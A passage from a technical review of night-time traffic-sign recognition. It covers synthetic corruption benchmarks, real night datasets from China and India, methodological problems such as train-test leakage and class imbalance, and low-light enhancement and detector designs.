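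Darkening with noise is a simple example. Let x be the brightness of a clean pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let d be the share of the light that remains, σ the strength of the noise, and ε a random number drawn afresh for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The corrupted pixel is:

y = clip(d × x + σ × ε)

The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Suppose a sign's white background is at 0.9, its digits are at 0.1, and the noise level σ is 0.02. As d falls from 0.5 to 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the difference between background and digits falls from 20 times the noise level to 8, 4, 2 and 0.8 times.

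Without the noise term, software could undo the darkening by dividing every pixel by d, apart from rounding.

The formula adds equal noise to white and black pixels, whereas a real sensor's shot noise increases with light. A more realistic version gives each pixel its own σ of √(d × N × x + r²) / N, where N is the number of electrons that a white pixel collects in the clean image and r is the read noise. With N at 10,000, r at 3 and d at 0.001, a white pixel collects 10 electrons and has an SNR of 2.3, as calculated earlier for a night scene.

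### Which corruptions did most harm

The most detailed experiments on artificially degraded sign images come from a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) built *CURE-TSR*, a classification dataset of about 2.2 million cropped images of 14 sign types, taken from videos of Belgian streets and a simulated city. They used commercial video-effects software to apply 12 types of corruption at five levels, which they set by eye. At level 1, a person can see the signs as well as in the original images, and at level 5, small and distant signs are nearly impossible to see.

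The main experiment used seven simple classifiers trained on 7,292 clean images of real signs. The classifiers were then tested on 3,334 images for each type and level of corruption, about 200,000 images in all.

- Codec error did most harm. It cut every classifier's accuracy by at least 30% at level 1 and at least 46% at level 5.
- Lens blur, Gaussian blur and overexposure each cost at least 27% at the severe levels.
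- Removing the colour cost classifiers that used colour at least 10% at the severe levels, but it made almost no difference to those that used only brightness.
- Darkening cost a few per cent at most.

The codec filter mixed pixels from different moments of the video, which moved parts of the sign out of place and sometimes out of the crop. Because this differs from ordinary compression, the result is weak evidence about the effect of losing fine detail in a normally compressed image.

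Darkening did little harm because the team rescaled each image before classifying it, partly by dividing it by its overall magnitude. That step gives the same output for an image at half brightness as for the original. This fits the prediction that a clean image with its brightness scaled down should be much easier to classify than a real night image.

The filter settings explain why overexposure was so much worse than darkening. They are measured in photographic stops, each of which doubles or halves the light, and range from 1 to 9 in either direction. Darkening by nine stops leaves 1/512 of the light. On the compressed brightness scale that image files use, a white of 240 out of 255 becomes roughly 14 and a black of 25 becomes roughly 1, so the digits survive as a faint pattern. Brightening by nine stops multiplies the light by 512, which pushes both the white and the black to the maximum,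 so no rescaling can recover the digits.

### The same corruptions in a detection test

*Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019) describes a companion dataset, CURE-TSD, for testing how well software finds and names signs in full video frames. It contains 5,733 videos with 1.72 million frames and was the test for a 2017 student competition. The winning entry had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.32 over the whole test set. The most severe level of degradation lowered the four best entries' precision by 0.17 and recall by 0.28 on average.

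*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) also reports a second analysis, which used only the real Belgian videos and the two best detectors. The table gives each detector's recall.

| Corruption | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Shadow | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Darkening | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Lens blur | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.04 |
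| Snow | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Dirty lens | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Codec error | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Overexposure | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Colour removed | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Haze | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Rain | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Detector 1 relied on colour and found no signs without it, while removing colour barely affected Detector 2. Darkness and haze also seem to have had little effect on Detector 2, but it missed 93% of the signs in the clean videos, so it had few detections to lose. It probably found only the largest and clearest signs, which stay detectable longest as the images get worse.

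Codec error and overexposure each reduced performance by more than 80%, averaged over the two detectors and four performance measures. Darkening, noise and blur each reduced it by between 30% and 48%, and shadow by 16%. These losses cannot be compared directly with those of the classifiers, which were trained only on clean images, because the detectors' training videos included corrupted versions and their performance was very low to begin with.

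Noise lowered the detectors' average recall from 0.18 to 0.07 but left their average precision at 0.50. They missed more signs, but their detections were no less reliable. This is the safer way to fail if the car can detect that it may have missed a sign.

### Corruption studies from 2025 and 2026

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined the confidence and accuracy of a small neural network trained on 19,610 clean CURE-TSR images and tested on the dataset's artificial snow and rain. At level 5, its accuracy, averaged over five training runs, fell below 70% in snow and to 57.9% in rain.

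The team also measured calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. In severe rain the error was more than 30 percentage points. The network was right 58% of the time, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was around 88% or higher. A driver-assistance system that accepted such a network's answers at 85% confidence would show many wrong signs.

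Motion blur had a milder effect in *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which reports tests of a standard network, trained on GTSRB, on computer-rendered German signs at three levels of blur. The network's robustness score, based on a series of statistical tests, fell from 0.90 without blur to 0.88 and then 0.84. The share of the image evidence behind its answers that lay on the sign rather than the background fell further, from 0.74 to 0.58. The network was still mostly right, but it relied more on the background.

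Poor images seem to affect traffic-light detection more than sign detection. *TigAug* (2025) describes tests of four detectors on traffic-light images with artificial weather, camera faults and changes to the lights. Detection scores (mAP) fell by 39.8% on average, by 50.3% in fog and by 63.5% with motion blur. A traffic light is often only a few pixels across and has no distinctive outline or text, so blur probably affects it more than it affects a sign.

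*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) compared four recent general-purpose detectors on everyday photographs and found that all of them still lost accuracy steadily as the corruption got stronger. Corruptions designed to test robustness reduced accuracy more than those designed to imitate ordinary losses of picture quality.

### What the design can and cannot establish

Corruption tests isolate the cause of a drop in accuracy. On the road, rain arrives with dark skies, spray, wet signs and different traffic, any of which could reduce accuracy. CURE-TSR uses the same 3,334 signs at every level, so a fall in accuracy as blur increases is due to the blur. The comparison can also show why accuracy falls, as it did with the detector that depended on colour.

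Ranking the corruptions is less reliable. Level 5 blur and level 5 darkness are equally severe only in the judgment of the people who set the levels, and the steps between levels are uneven. In the Belgian videos, the noise settings are 20, 40, 60, 70 and 71, so the top two levels are nearly identical. A team that had limited overexposure to three stops would have found it far less harmful. Temel, Chen and AlRegib add that how dark an image looks depends on the display, which makes darkening levels set by eye particularly unreliable.

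For night driving, the larger trouble is what a darkened daytime picture leaves out.

- It contains no headlight glare, and so none of the flare that hides nearby signs.
- It contains no retroreflection. The sky stays brighter than the sign, and the test cannot tell new sheeting from worn.
- It contains no real sensor noise. Adding noise afterwards helps, but simple added noise lacks the blotches that a camera's processing leaves.
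- It usually changes one thing at a time, whereas a real night brings smear and noise along with the darkness. CURE-TSD applies each corruption separately, and its test scores therefore miss any harm that comes from the combination.

A tester can add noise and smear to a darkened image with a few lines of code. Retroreflection and flare are harder to imitate and require a physical simulation of the scene, because they depend on the sheeting, the headlamps and the lens.

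### Whether artificial robustness carries over

An unrealistic test can still be useful if the systems that do well on it also do well in real bad conditions. Temel, Alshawi and colleagues found that the corruptions affected detectors similarly in real and simulated scenes, with an average rank correlation of 0.915 for recall and 0.781 for precision (1 would be perfect agreement). They conclude that simulator tests can predict robustness in similar real situations. But the same software filters produced the bad conditions in both sets of videos, so the result supports using simulated streets in place of filmed ones and leaves open whether artificial rain affects detectors as real rain does.

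Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared artificial and real degradation more directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They tested segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sign and so on. They scored many models trained on ordinary street scenes, first on 15 artificial corruptions and then on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across the models, the average score under artificial corruption correlated at 0.759 with the score in real conditions, and the team concludes that artificial tests are a reasonable stand-in.

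Results for individual conditions varied much more. Performance in artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, with a correlation of 0.867, although the two kinds of snow look quite different to a person. The correlation between artificial and real fog was only 0.349, and artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Changes in brightness had a correlation of 0.270 with real night, accounting for about 7% of the variation between models. One reason may be that the brightness corruption in this widely used set makes images lighter. The set has no corruption that imitates night.

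The overall correlation of 0.759 may also overstate how well the method works. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, and better models tend to score higher on all images, clean or corrupted. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) removes that effect by measuring how much better a model does than its clean accuracy would predict. On photographs of everyday objects, this extra robustness to artificial changes often did not carry over to natural ones.

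*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It sorts 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs and lighting changes, according to whether training against one helped against another. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when they came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones, so a model's robustness to blurs barely predicts its robustness to lighting changes.

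They then built artificial benchmarks of six corruptions each and compared them with five natural changes, including drawings of objects and unusual viewpoints. Benchmarks that drew on only two categories had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 with the natural changes, and those that drew on all six had 0.68 to 0.76, so variety helped modestly. They also cite earlier work in which robustness to artificial blur strongly predicted robustness to real blur, so a corruption that closely reproduces the physics can be a good guide to its real counterpart.

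Results for snow and rain on signs suggest that varied training images alone may not be enough. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also trained a network with AugMix, a popular method that mixes several generic image changes. It scored 29.7% in severe artificial rain, about half the score of the network trained only on clean images.

All these correlations show which model does better, but a carmaker also needs to know how well each model does. If three classifiers score 95%, 90% and 85% in artificial darkness and 70%, 60% and 50% at night, the correlation is perfect, yet the best classifier's error rate is 30% at night, six times the 5% measured in the artificial test.

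*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one small experiment on real changes of brightness in GTSRB. Researchers separated dim images from bright ones in the ten most common sign classes and tested classifiers across the change. Ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy, whereas artificial darkening in CURE-TSR lowered accuracy by a few per cent. The text describes the dim images as night-time ones, but Stallkamp and colleagues filmed only by day, so the images must show shade, dull weather or signs against a bright sky. The two experiments also used different training data and networks, which could explain part of the gap. Still, if ordinary daytime dimness can lower accuracy this much, a classifier's tolerance of artificial darkening is weak evidence that it can read signs at night.

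## Benchmarks made of real night images

Because artificial darkening is a weak guide to performance at night, a few teams have photographed signs after dark and tested recognition on the photographs. Mishra and Lone (2025), in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, compare 12 datasets that contain traffic signs. Only two, their own from India and one from China, consist mainly of night images. TS-1M, the million-image collection that *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* introduces, mixes night scenes with its other images. Its four special tests cover unfamiliar regions, rare signs, unclear images and signs paired with written descriptions, but not night.

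### Night photographs from 17 Chinese cities

Lin and colleagues built the Chinese Nighttime Traffic Sign Sample Set (CNTSSS) from 4,062 images of city streets, highways and rural roads, taken between dusk and deep night in clear or rainy weather. To check that the images were dark, the team averaged the brightness of each one on a scale from 0 to 255 and counted an average below 100 as night. The images contain 7,687 signs, and the average box around a sign is 31 pixels wide and 19 high.

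The dataset's main strength is that it is split by city. The 786 test images come from Chengdu, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tianjin, and the 3,276 training images come from the other 13 cities. No physical sign can appear in both sets, so a detector scores well only if it works on streets it was not trained on. But all four test cities are very large, so the test may include few unlit country roads.

The labels are much coarser than a car needs. CNTSSS has three classes: prohibitory signs (64% of the total), mandatory signs (22%) and warning signs (14%). A speed limit is a prohibitory sign, so a detector that finds a 50 sign and labels it prohibitory counts as correct, even if the digits are unreadable.

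Lin and colleagues trained 12 detectors on the set. Their own, YOLO-LLTS, did best, with an mAP@50 of 81.2%, a precision of 88.3% and a recall of 74.9%. At the threshold they used, it therefore missed about a quarter of the signs in single images, although it had to distinguish only three classes. It failed mainly on roads without street lamps, on very small signs and on signs partly hidden by barriers. The team also reports that CNTSSS has no images taken in heavy fog or heavy rain.

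The runner-up scored 79.9%, so its gap to the top score means little. The test set holds roughly 1,500 signs, at 1.9 per image, so a recall of 75% has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of signs alone. Training settings matter more than the choice of signs. Mishra and Lone ran three of the same networks on CNTSSS and got scores 3 to 5 points lower, with another network, YOLO-TS, just ahead of YOLO-LLTS.

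### The night part of an older benchmark

CCTSDB2021, a dataset from Changsha University of Science and Technology, uses the same three classes. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026) describes it as covering five levels of sign size and six weather conditions. Lin and colleagues counted 16,356 training images, of which only about 700 (4%) show night scenes. They picked 500 night images from the 1,500 test images and scored detectors on those.

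YOLO-LLTS reached an mAP@50 of 87.8% on these images, and YOLOv8-L, a widely used general-purpose detector, reached 80.5%. Both networks scored lower on CNTSSS (81.2% and 75.1%), where every training image showed dusk or night. A few hundred night images among many daytime ones may be enough to train a detector to work at night. The higher scores could also be due to easier night images in CCTSDB2021 or to its training set, which is five times as large.

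Scores on the other 1,000 test images could help to separate these explanations. If a detector scored 88% on the night images and 90% on the others, night would have lowered its score by only 2 points, but if it scored 98% on the others, night would have lowered it by 10. Lin and colleagues report only the night scores.

### Night scenes made by software

Two further benchmarks, TT100K-night and GTSDB-night, contain no night photographs despite their names. Lin and colleagues made them from daytime images with CycleGAN, a pair of neural networks that learn to turn day pictures into night pictures and back. The networks learn from separate collections of day and night photographs, which don't need to show the same places. Training penalises them for differences between an original day picture and the version converted to night and back. The original labels and boxes carry over, so the images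 don't need to be labelled again, which is the most expensive part of building a dataset.

Unlike CNTSSS, TT100K-night (45 classes) and GTSDB-night (43 classes) keep individual speed limits as separate classes, so a detector has to read the number. But the brightness of a sign in a generated night scene is a guess, as it is in a darkened daytime picture. The software may also preserve digits that a real camera would have lost in noise, or garble digits while the label stays the same. Mishra and Lone object that such images contain unrealistic artefacts and lack real glare, reflections and sensor noise. Lin and colleagues agree that converted daytime images cannot accurately assess performance at night, and give this as their reason for collecting CNTSSS.

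Scores on the generated night sets are lower than on the real ones, with YOLOv8-L reaching 65.2% on TT100K-night and 61.6% on GTSDB-night. The detectors had many more classes to tell apart on the generated sets, so the lower scores do not show that generated night images are harder than real ones. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* notes that one model cannot be scored across datasets with different class lists without merging classes, which changes the task. Image size also matters, because Lin and colleagues shrank every picture to 640 by 640 pixels. A 30-pixel sign in a 2,048-pixel TT100K image became about 9 pixels wide, too small for its digits to be legible in any light.

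Comparing the detectors' rankings avoids some of these problems. Across the 12 detectors, the rank correlation between CNTSSS and TT100K-night is only about 0.29. One detector, GOLD-YOLO-L, came second on CNTSSS and ninth on TT100K-night. The rankings on the two sets of real night images, CNTSSS and the night part of CCTSDB2021, do not match well either, with a rank correlation of about 0.43. A carmaker that chose a detector from any one of these tables would have little assurance that it was the best at night.

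### Six districts in India

Mishra and Lone's Indian Nighttime Traffic Sign Dataset (INTSD) is larger and has far more detailed labels. Of its 11,016 images, 10,004 show night scenes and 1,012 show the same routes by day. Signs appear in 6,004 of the night images, and testers can use the other 4,000 to check for false alarms. Most images are frames from videos that the team filmed at 30 frames a second with an action camera costing about $60. The rest come from Samsung, Apple and Google phones.

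The cameras produced images at two resolutions, roughly 1.2 million and 14 million pixels. The team also recorded each image's camera type, whether it was raining, and whether the picture suffered from low light, blur or glare, so a tester could score performance under each condition separately.

Annotators drew a box around every sign they could see and gave it one of 41 classes. A second check found that they had overlooked 3.12% of the signs and mislabelled 0.47%, and a third check found no further labelling errors. Four of the classes cover things that sign-reading software tends to get wrong:

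- advertisements, mostly billboards
- tampered signs, which are rusted, broken or covered with posters
- general warning boards, such as those for diversions
- an "unknown" class for signs that blur, glare, distance or an obstacle has made unreadable

The unknown class tests whether software can report that it cannot read a sign. LENS-Net, the team's own network, labelled 62% of the signs in this class as unknown and assigned the other 38% to other classes. Of all the signs it labelled unknown, 69% belonged to the class. Software that treated "unknown" as "unreadable" would therefore still act on many guesses.

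INTSD has 41 classes but puts all speed limits in one, called "speed". LENS-Net recognised 96% of the signs in that class, which shows that it can tell a speed sign from other signs at night, but not whether it can tell a 50 from an 80. CNTSSS and CCTSDB2021 do not test this distinction either. The only "night" sets here that test it are the two that CycleGAN generated.

### Seventy per cent accuracy, 27% recall

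INTSD's classes vary widely in size. The five largest are advertisements (4,204), direction signs (2,911), unknown signs (1,773), left-curve signs (855) and speed signs (851), and they account for 75% of the 14,044 labelled objects. Some classes have only two or three examples. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on a few classes, and Mishra and Lone's classification results show how much it can differ from macro-averaged recall.

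| Network | Accuracy | Macro-averaged recall |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-L | 70.3% | 26.5% |
| YOLOv12-L | 67.7% | 39.6% |
| DeiT | 82.1% | 59.7% |
| CLIP | 82.5% | 68.1% |
| YOLO-TS | 89.7% | 74.4% |
| LENS-Net | 88.6% | 75.6% |

YOLOv10-L's accuracy and recall are almost exactly what a network would score if it correctly named 87% of the objects in the five largest classes but only 18% of those in the other 36. Such a network would recognise billboards and direction boards well but miss most of the signs that tell a driver what to do. The two measures also rank the networks differently, with YOLOv10-L ahead of YOLOv12-L on accuracy but 13 points behind it on recall.

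Accuracy and macro-averaged recall are much closer on CNTSSS, where Mishra and Lone found 86.0% and 84.2% respectively for YOLOv10-L. The dataset has three fairly large classes and few rare signs, so the network's weakness on them doesn't show up there.

Macro-averaged recall can shift noticeably with a single image when classes are tiny. Each of the 41 classes contributes up to 2.4 points to the average, so recognising one image in a class with two examples adds 1.2 points if the evaluator pools all the results. LENS-Net leads YOLO-TS on recall by 1.1 points, about as much as a single image of a narrow-road sign contributes. Recall for individual large classes is steadier and more useful for judging safety. In an appendix, Mishra and Lone report that LENS-Net recognised 97% of stop signs but only 72% of no-entry signs.

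### Training by day and testing at night

In the main experiment on INTSD, Mishra and Lone tested whether software trained only on daytime images can recognise signs at night. They used eight sign classes that INTSD shares with an earlier collection of Indian signs photographed by day. They trained three networks on the day images alone, then with night images added, and tested both versions of each on INTSD's night scenes.

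The detectors trained only on day images almost completely failed, with an mAP@50 of about 5 to 6%. With night images in training, they reached 92 to 94%. Classification of cropped signs was much less affected. Two classifiers trained only on day images had an accuracy of 72%, which rose to 96% with night images in training, and the accuracy of a third rose from 84% to 93%.

Some of this gain could come simply from having more training data, which usually helps whatever the images show. As a control, Mishra and Lone reduced the number of night images to match the number of day images and trained again. Scores still recovered to above 90%, and the researchers conclude that night images provide something that daytime images lack.

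The control does not fully separate the effect of night images from the effect of having more images. If the day set had 1,000 images, adding 1,000 night images would double the total. A stricter control would keep the total at 1,000, with 500 images of each kind. But doubling a set of daytime images would hardly raise a detector from 5% to 92%, so the larger number of images is a poor explanation for most of the gain.

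### Was it the darkness?

The day and night training images came from different collections, so adding INTSD's night images also changed the roads, the framing of the street and the way annotators drew boxes, and introduced images from a cheap camera. Any of these differences can make a detector worse on daytime images.

The results suggest that some of them did. Based on the earlier estimates, darkness might be expected to impair detection of well-kept signs less than classification. In this experiment, the detectors scored only 5% on mAP@50, while day-trained classifiers still named about three-quarters of the cropped signs correctly. A proportional drop in confidence cannot explain the detectors' score, because mAP@50 depends on how a detector ranks its boxes, and such a drop leaves the ranking unchanged. The detectors must have missed most of the signs, put their boxes in the wrong place,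 named the signs wrongly or ranked many false boxes above the true ones.

Differences in how annotators draw boxes could explain part of this. Suppose the daytime annotators included the small plate below a sign in its box and INTSD's annotators did not. For a sign 20 pixels square with a plate 25 pixels high, the detector would learn to draw a box of 20 by 45 pixels. Its overlap with the INTSD box would be 400/900, or 44%, and the detection would count as wrong although the detector had found the sign. Framing could also matter, because a detector that learned from large, close signs may overlook the small ones that dominate INTSD.

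Other evidence also suggests that darkness alone does not make detectors fail. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of an industrial system on the chipmaker Qualcomm's own recordings from more than 60 countries. The system missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day. The paper offers two plausible reasons: retroreflective signs have high contrast under headlights, and cars drive more slowly at night, which gives the software more frames of each sign.

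This system tracks signs over many frames, whereas INTSD's scores are for single images, so the tests are very different. The recordings are also not public, and the night and day drives may have been on different streets. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that night makes signs almost undetectable. It fits better with the scores on CCTSDB2021, where ordinary detectors reached about 80% even though only 4% of the training images were taken at night.

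INTSD's 1,012 daytime images would allow a much better test. They show the same routes through the same kinds of camera as the night images, and Mishra and Lone offer them for research on converting day scenes into night ones. Running the day-trained detectors on them would show how much accuracy the detectors lose from the change of camera and place alone. If a detector scored 90% on the daytime images and 5% at night, darkness would explain the drop. If it scored 10% on the daytime images, it would be failing on INTSD's roads and cameras even by day.

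*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) uses a cleaner design to study pedestrian detection. The team first trained detectors on the daytime images of one dataset, then tested them on that dataset's day and night images. The gap between the two scores is a fairer measure of how much darkness reduces detection performance. The team then continued the training with generated night images, a mixture of generated and real ones, or all the real ones, and tested every version on real night scenes. They varied the number of real images in the mixtures as a percentage of the generated ones, so a rate of 10% adds 100 real images to 1,000 generated ones. The same experiment on signs would show how many real night images a carmaker has to collect and label.

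Mishra and Lone's experiment is good evidence that adding images from the roads and cameras in question helps a great deal. The fall to 5% probably overstates the effect of darkness alone. The classification results, 72 to 84% without night images and 93 to 96% with them, are a more believable guide to that effect, though they also depend on the camera and place.

### The same sign in training and test

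The scores above 90% may also be too high because of how Mishra and Lone divided INTSD. They used five-fold cross-validation, which meant splitting the images into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had been the test set. They describe balancing the sign classes across the five parts but mention no rule for keeping all images of one sign together. According to their table of datasets, the same physical sign can appear in several INTSD images, so some signs may have been in both the training and test images.

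The team kept one video frame per second to avoid near-identical neighbours, but a car takes several seconds to pass a sign. At 40 km/h it covers 11 m per second, so a sign visible from 60 m down to 15 m appears in about four of the selected frames. If the split is random, the chance that the other three frames all land in the test set with a given test frame is (1/5)³, or 0.8%. In more than 99% of cases, the training set therefore contains the same sign, on the same pole against the same shopfronts. For a sign with only two frames, the chance is still 80%.

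GTSRB avoids this problem by keeping all images of a sign in the same split, and CNTSSS avoids it by holding out whole cities. Signs shared between training and test images may partly explain why the same networks score much higher on INTSD than on CNTSSS. In Mishra and Lone's own runs, YOLO-TS reached an mAP@50 of 90.8% on INTSD and 76.5% on CNTSSS, and YOLOv10-L reached 90.0% and 68.8%. The two datasets also differ in the size and type of their signs, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from shared signs.

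Some of the test signs may also appear in INTSD's training images, but they do not appear in the other collection. Part of the measured gain from night training may therefore come from having trained on the same signs. A tester could easily make a fairer comparison by training on five of INTSD's six districts and testing on the sixth, repeating this until each district has been the test set once.

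A later study, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), accepted the overlap for a different purpose. It examines how a recogniser trained on INTSD copes with continuous video on a small in-car computer. Its main test videos are the raw recordings from which Mishra and Lone took their images. Because the roads and cameras are the same, any drop in performance must come from the switch to continuous video, but scores on those videos cannot show how the recogniser would do on a new road. Another part of the test partly addresses this by using signs with unfamiliar shapes, materials and lettering, and some sign types that are missing from the 41 classes.

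### Night scenes that never reach the test

Mishra and Lone discarded frames in which glare or motion blur made every sign unreadable. This is sensible for training, since a network learns little from a label on an unreadable image, but it removes some of the worst moments of night driving from the test. Suppose a drive produces 1,000 frames with a sign in view and the annotators discard 100. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of the remaining frames scores 90%, but it has found the sign in only 81% of the original 1,000.

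How much the missing bad frames matter to a car depends on how they are spread. If they are scattered, the car can still see the sign in the next frame. But a line of oncoming headlights could spoil every frame as a car approaches a sign. The car would then miss the sign, and the benchmark would contain no frames from that approach. Researchers could count how often this happens in the raw recordings behind INTSD, which still contain the bad frames.

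Every night benchmark, including Qualcomm's, also leaves out signs that annotators cannot see in the image. A sign whose sheeting has worn out may be no brighter than the road around it, so annotators draw no box, and if the detector misses the sign too, the benchmark does not count the miss. Checking the same dark image again cannot solve this, because the camera did not capture the sign clearly enough to see. The score therefore measures only how well software finds signs that a person can find in the same image.

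The remedy is to list the signs from another source, such as a daytime drive along the same road or the road authority's inventory, and check which of them the software found at night. INTSD's daytime images of the same routes could provide a small version of that list. The list would also show which signs are missing from the night images because of their sheeting. A road crew can replace those signs, which better software cannot recover.

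## Experiments with methods for reading signs in low light

Some signs are too dim for any software to read, but many night images contain more information than a network trained on daytime images can use. According to *WTEFNet* (2025), which describes a low-light detector for driver assistance, most attempts to use that information fall into three groups. Some brighten the image and then run an ordinary detector on it. Others train the brightening step and the detector together. The rest change how the detector learns, for example by training it to respond similarly to day and night scenes. Researchers working on sign recognition have also tried finer feature maps for small signs and, more recently, general models that process both images and text.

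### Brightening the image first

Many brightening methods build on Retinex theory, which treats an image as the light falling on each surface multiplied by the share that the surface reflects. Software that estimates the light can divide it out. Suppose a sign's white background has a brightness of 0.09, its digits have a brightness of 0.01, and the software estimates that the scene has a tenth of normal light. Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.9 and 0.1, as in a clear daytime image, so the edge filters of a network trained on daytime images should respond at full strength.

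The division amplifies the noise as much as the signal, so, like any contrast stretching, it cannot recover detail hidden by noise. The network receives a bright but very noisy sign, which is also unlike anything in its daytime training images.

Brightening an image can make a legible sign unreadable. Good reflective sheeting often makes a sign one of the brightest things in a night scene. If the average brightness of the image is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, software with a target average of 0.5 multiplies every pixel by ten. A sign with white at 0.5 and digits that flare has raised to 0.12 would come out at 5 and 1.2. Both values would be cut to 1, and the digits would vanish. Methods that estimate the light separately for each part of the image reduce this problem, but they rely on assumptions to decide whether a bright disc is a white surface or a well-lit patch.

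Brightening poor images looked fairly promising at first. In *Automatic Signboard Recognition in Low Quality Night Images*, Kagde, Choudhary and colleagues (2023) used a modified version of MIRNet, a network that restores poor photographs, to enhance images before the general-purpose detector YOLOv4 processed them. They trained MIRNet on 300 pairs of dark and well-lit photographs of general scenes, because GTSRB has no such pairs. On 1,600 poor images picked by hand from GTSRB's test set, enhancement raised the detector's mAP@50 from 84.78% to 90.18%.

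Despite the paper's title, GTSRB contains no night images, so this experiment tested dim, blurred and noisy pictures taken by day. On the full test set, mAP@50 rose only from 96.65% to 96.75%. If mAP@50 averaged like accuracy, the 5.4-point gain on an eighth of the images would have raised it by about 0.7 points. The team enhanced only the images it had picked out as poor. A car would need software to make that choice for every frame, and a wrong choice could spoil a good image.

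The choice of enhancer seems to matter little for detecting large objects. *Towards Perfection* (2025) reports detection scores on ExDark, a set of dark photographs of everyday things such as buses, cats and chairs. After enhancement by five existing methods, the mean score ranged only from 79.3% to 81.2%. A bus has a large outline that remains visible in a badly degraded image, whereas a speed limit depends on a few thin strokes. *UTA-Sign* (2025) criticises low-light detectors in general because they were mostly designed for large objects and not for fine detail that carries meaning.

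### Training the enhancer with the detector

An enhancer trained to make pictures look good may not preserve the difference between a 5 and an 8. *AMIEOD* (2026) describes several earlier detectors that address this by building the enhancement from operations that can be adjusted in training. The detector's errors then determine how much to brighten, sharpen or change the contrast.

LENS-Net, the network that Mishra and Lone built alongside INTSD, uses a small network with about 49,000 parameters to predict gamma, brightness and sharpening settings for each image. Gamma correction raises every pixel value to a power. With a gamma of 0.5, a dim sign's values of 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.3 and 0.1, which widens the gap between them from 0.08 to 0.2. A bright sign's white rises from 0.5 to 0.71, still below the maximum. Sharpening adds back a multiple of the difference between the image and a blurred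 copy. A penalty during training pulls all three settings towards values that leave the image unchanged, so the network should alter an image only where this helps detection.

Mishra and Lone first trained the small network with the detector frozen, then trained both together. They also added distortions to the training images, including changes in brightness and colour, compression, noise, blur and small rotations, so the small network would learn to undo them.

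LENS-Net uses an ordinary YOLOv8 detector with 11.1 million parameters, so the two can be compared fairly directly. On INTSD, the plain YOLOv8 reached an mAP@50 of 90.1%, and LENS-Net reached 94.5% with 0.4% more parameters. Some of the gain may come from the distorted training images, which could also be used to train a plain YOLOv8.

Joint training does not guarantee an improvement. Lin and colleagues tested an earlier sign detector that has trainable filters for exposure, tone and brightness. When they trained it on CNTSSS, it scored 48.9%, against 75.1% for YOLOv8-L, a gap so large that the retraining may have gone wrong. On the night images of CCTSDB2021, they used the version trained by the detector's developers. It found more signs than YOLOv8-L (a recall of 80.7% against 74.4%), but its mAP@50 was lower (78.1% against 80.5%).

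### Finer feature maps and YOLO-LLTS

A detector turns an image into a series of feature maps, grids in which each cell summarises a patch of the image. For a 640-pixel image, a typical YOLO network uses grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. A sign 9 pixels wide covers about one cell of the finest grid but less than a third of a cell's width in the coarsest, where the surrounding road dominates the cell's summary.

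YOLO-LLTS, the detector that Lin and colleagues built from YOLOv8, has three additions:

- Finer maps. The network resizes its deeper maps to 160 by 160 cells before combining them, so the 9-pixel sign covers a little over two cells in each direction.
- Attention. Four maps that take in different amounts of the surroundings exchange information, and the network learns which channels and positions in each deserve more weight.
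- Enhancement. This module works on 64 channels of features that the network computes from the image, and a parallel branch carries fine detail around it in case the enhancement loses some.

The enhancement module brightens the features and then applies two fixed formulas, the first for contrast and the second for edges:

C(x) = γ × (x − mean of x) + mean of x

E(y) = y + δ × |y − blurred y|

The team set γ to 2, which doubles each value's distance from the mean, and δ to 2.5. The edge formula amplifies specks of noise as much as the edges of digits, so a value that differs from its blurred surroundings by 0.1 gains 0.25 in either case.

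Lin and colleagues then removed the modules in turn and retrained the detector on CNTSSS. They measured speed on a desktop graphics card.

| Version | mAP@50 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-L, unchanged | 75.1% | 100 |
| With finer maps | 77.6% | 112 |
| With enhancement | 78.3% | 74 |
| With finer maps and enhancement | 79.5% | 79 |
| With finer maps and attention | 79.6% | 102 |
| With all three | 81.2% | 82 |

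Enhancement alone adds 3.2 points, more than the finer maps do. In a detector that already has finer maps and attention, it adds only 1.6 points and reduces speed by a fifth. Finer maps and attention together supply 4.5 of the total 6.1 points without brightening the image or slowing the detector.

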